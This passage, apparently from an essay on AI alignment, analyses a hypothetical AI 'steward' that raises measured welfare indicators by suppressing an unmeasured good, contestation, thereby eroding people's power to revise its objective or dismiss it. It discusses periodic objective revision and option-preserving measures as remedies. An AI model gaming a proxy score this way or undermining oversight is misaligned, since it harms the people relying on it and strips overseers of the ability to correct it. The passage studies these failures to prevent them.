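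How much it helps to limit the number of options a steward searches depends on how common very large errors are in the indicators. Afrin and Shihab assume they are rare, and their upper bound on how much judges overrate the winning option then grows slowly, by a factor of only about 2.4 when a search expands from 10 options to a million. If very large errors are common, as in the heavy-tailed cases that El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse, the limit has to be much stricter. It may also be impossible to enforce, since outsiders might see only the plan a steward proposes and not the million it considered first.

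### Revising the indicators in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prefer remedies such as letting people change the AI's objective as the world changes. At each review, people pick the goods where a little more of the shared resources would help people most. The AI improves those until the next review, when people choose again or switch it off.

If the society in the example starts with health, income and speech at −1 and contestation at 1.06, true welfare is −1.94. The three measured goods most need improvement, so a steward that raises them by lowering contestation increases welfare until all four goods reach 0. Up to that point, the steward's apparent success is real. If people then change the objective or stop the steward, they keep the whole gain. Otherwise, the steward keeps lowering contestation to raise the same three indicators, and welfare falls to −4.14.

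Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regularly revising the measures improves welfare under certain conditions. The AI must not waste resources, so it may reduce an unmeasured good only when doing so raises a measured one. It must also change the world slowly enough for people to react between reviews. If it can waste resources, people can guarantee no better outcome than switching it off immediately and gaining nothing.

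The proof also assumes that people can see the whole state of the world at each review and know what they value most in it. A harm that takes decades to appear would go undetected in many reviews.

Above all, people must still be able to revise the objective, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the AI must not hinder this. If the list of measured goods omits contestation, the steward's pursuit of a higher score destroys people's power to correct the objective. Other omissions are less dangerous because people who still control the list can fix them, for example by adding free speech in year twenty.

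### Would preserved options cover what nobody listed?

People can't list everything they value, but they might protect much of it by measuring whether their options stay open. Suppose nobody thought to include a small regional language among the indicators. A good measure of options would still fall when people could no longer raise a child in that language.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems give this hope some support, since they apply only to scores that omit at least one good entirely. A measure of options that fell whenever any valued good fell would omit nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that any rise in the score is a real improvement if the AI keeps every unlisted good unchanged and the score values the listed goods correctly. The steward that doubled resources and left contestation at 0 is an example.

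Including a good in the score is not enough if its weight is too small. Suppose the measure of options adds contestation to the score with a hundredth of the weight of each other good. The steward then maximizes the score by lowering contestation to −4.32, and true welfare falls to −3.47, only slightly better than if contestation were left out. Any broad measure of options, including Heitzig and Potham's formula for human power, carries this risk because it covers so many things at once.

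A measure of options can also miss the loss of something people are still free to choose. If AI companions became so pleasant that most people stopped making human friends, everyone would still be free to make some. The measure would not show the change, even though some people would regard it as a loss. The suffering of animals on the steward's farms might not affect anyone's options either.

People may be able to take up each of several options on its own but not all of them together. A society might have enough trained people to revive its courts, its universities or its local government, but not all three. A measure that checked each option separately would show no loss.

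Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that it will remain difficult to keep an AI from affecting a large and unknown set of goods. People could start with a narrower rule that forbids the steward from reducing their ability to change the indicators, inspect the records or dismiss the steward, whatever it offers in return. People who noticed the regional language dying could then do something about it, though the rule would not save the language.
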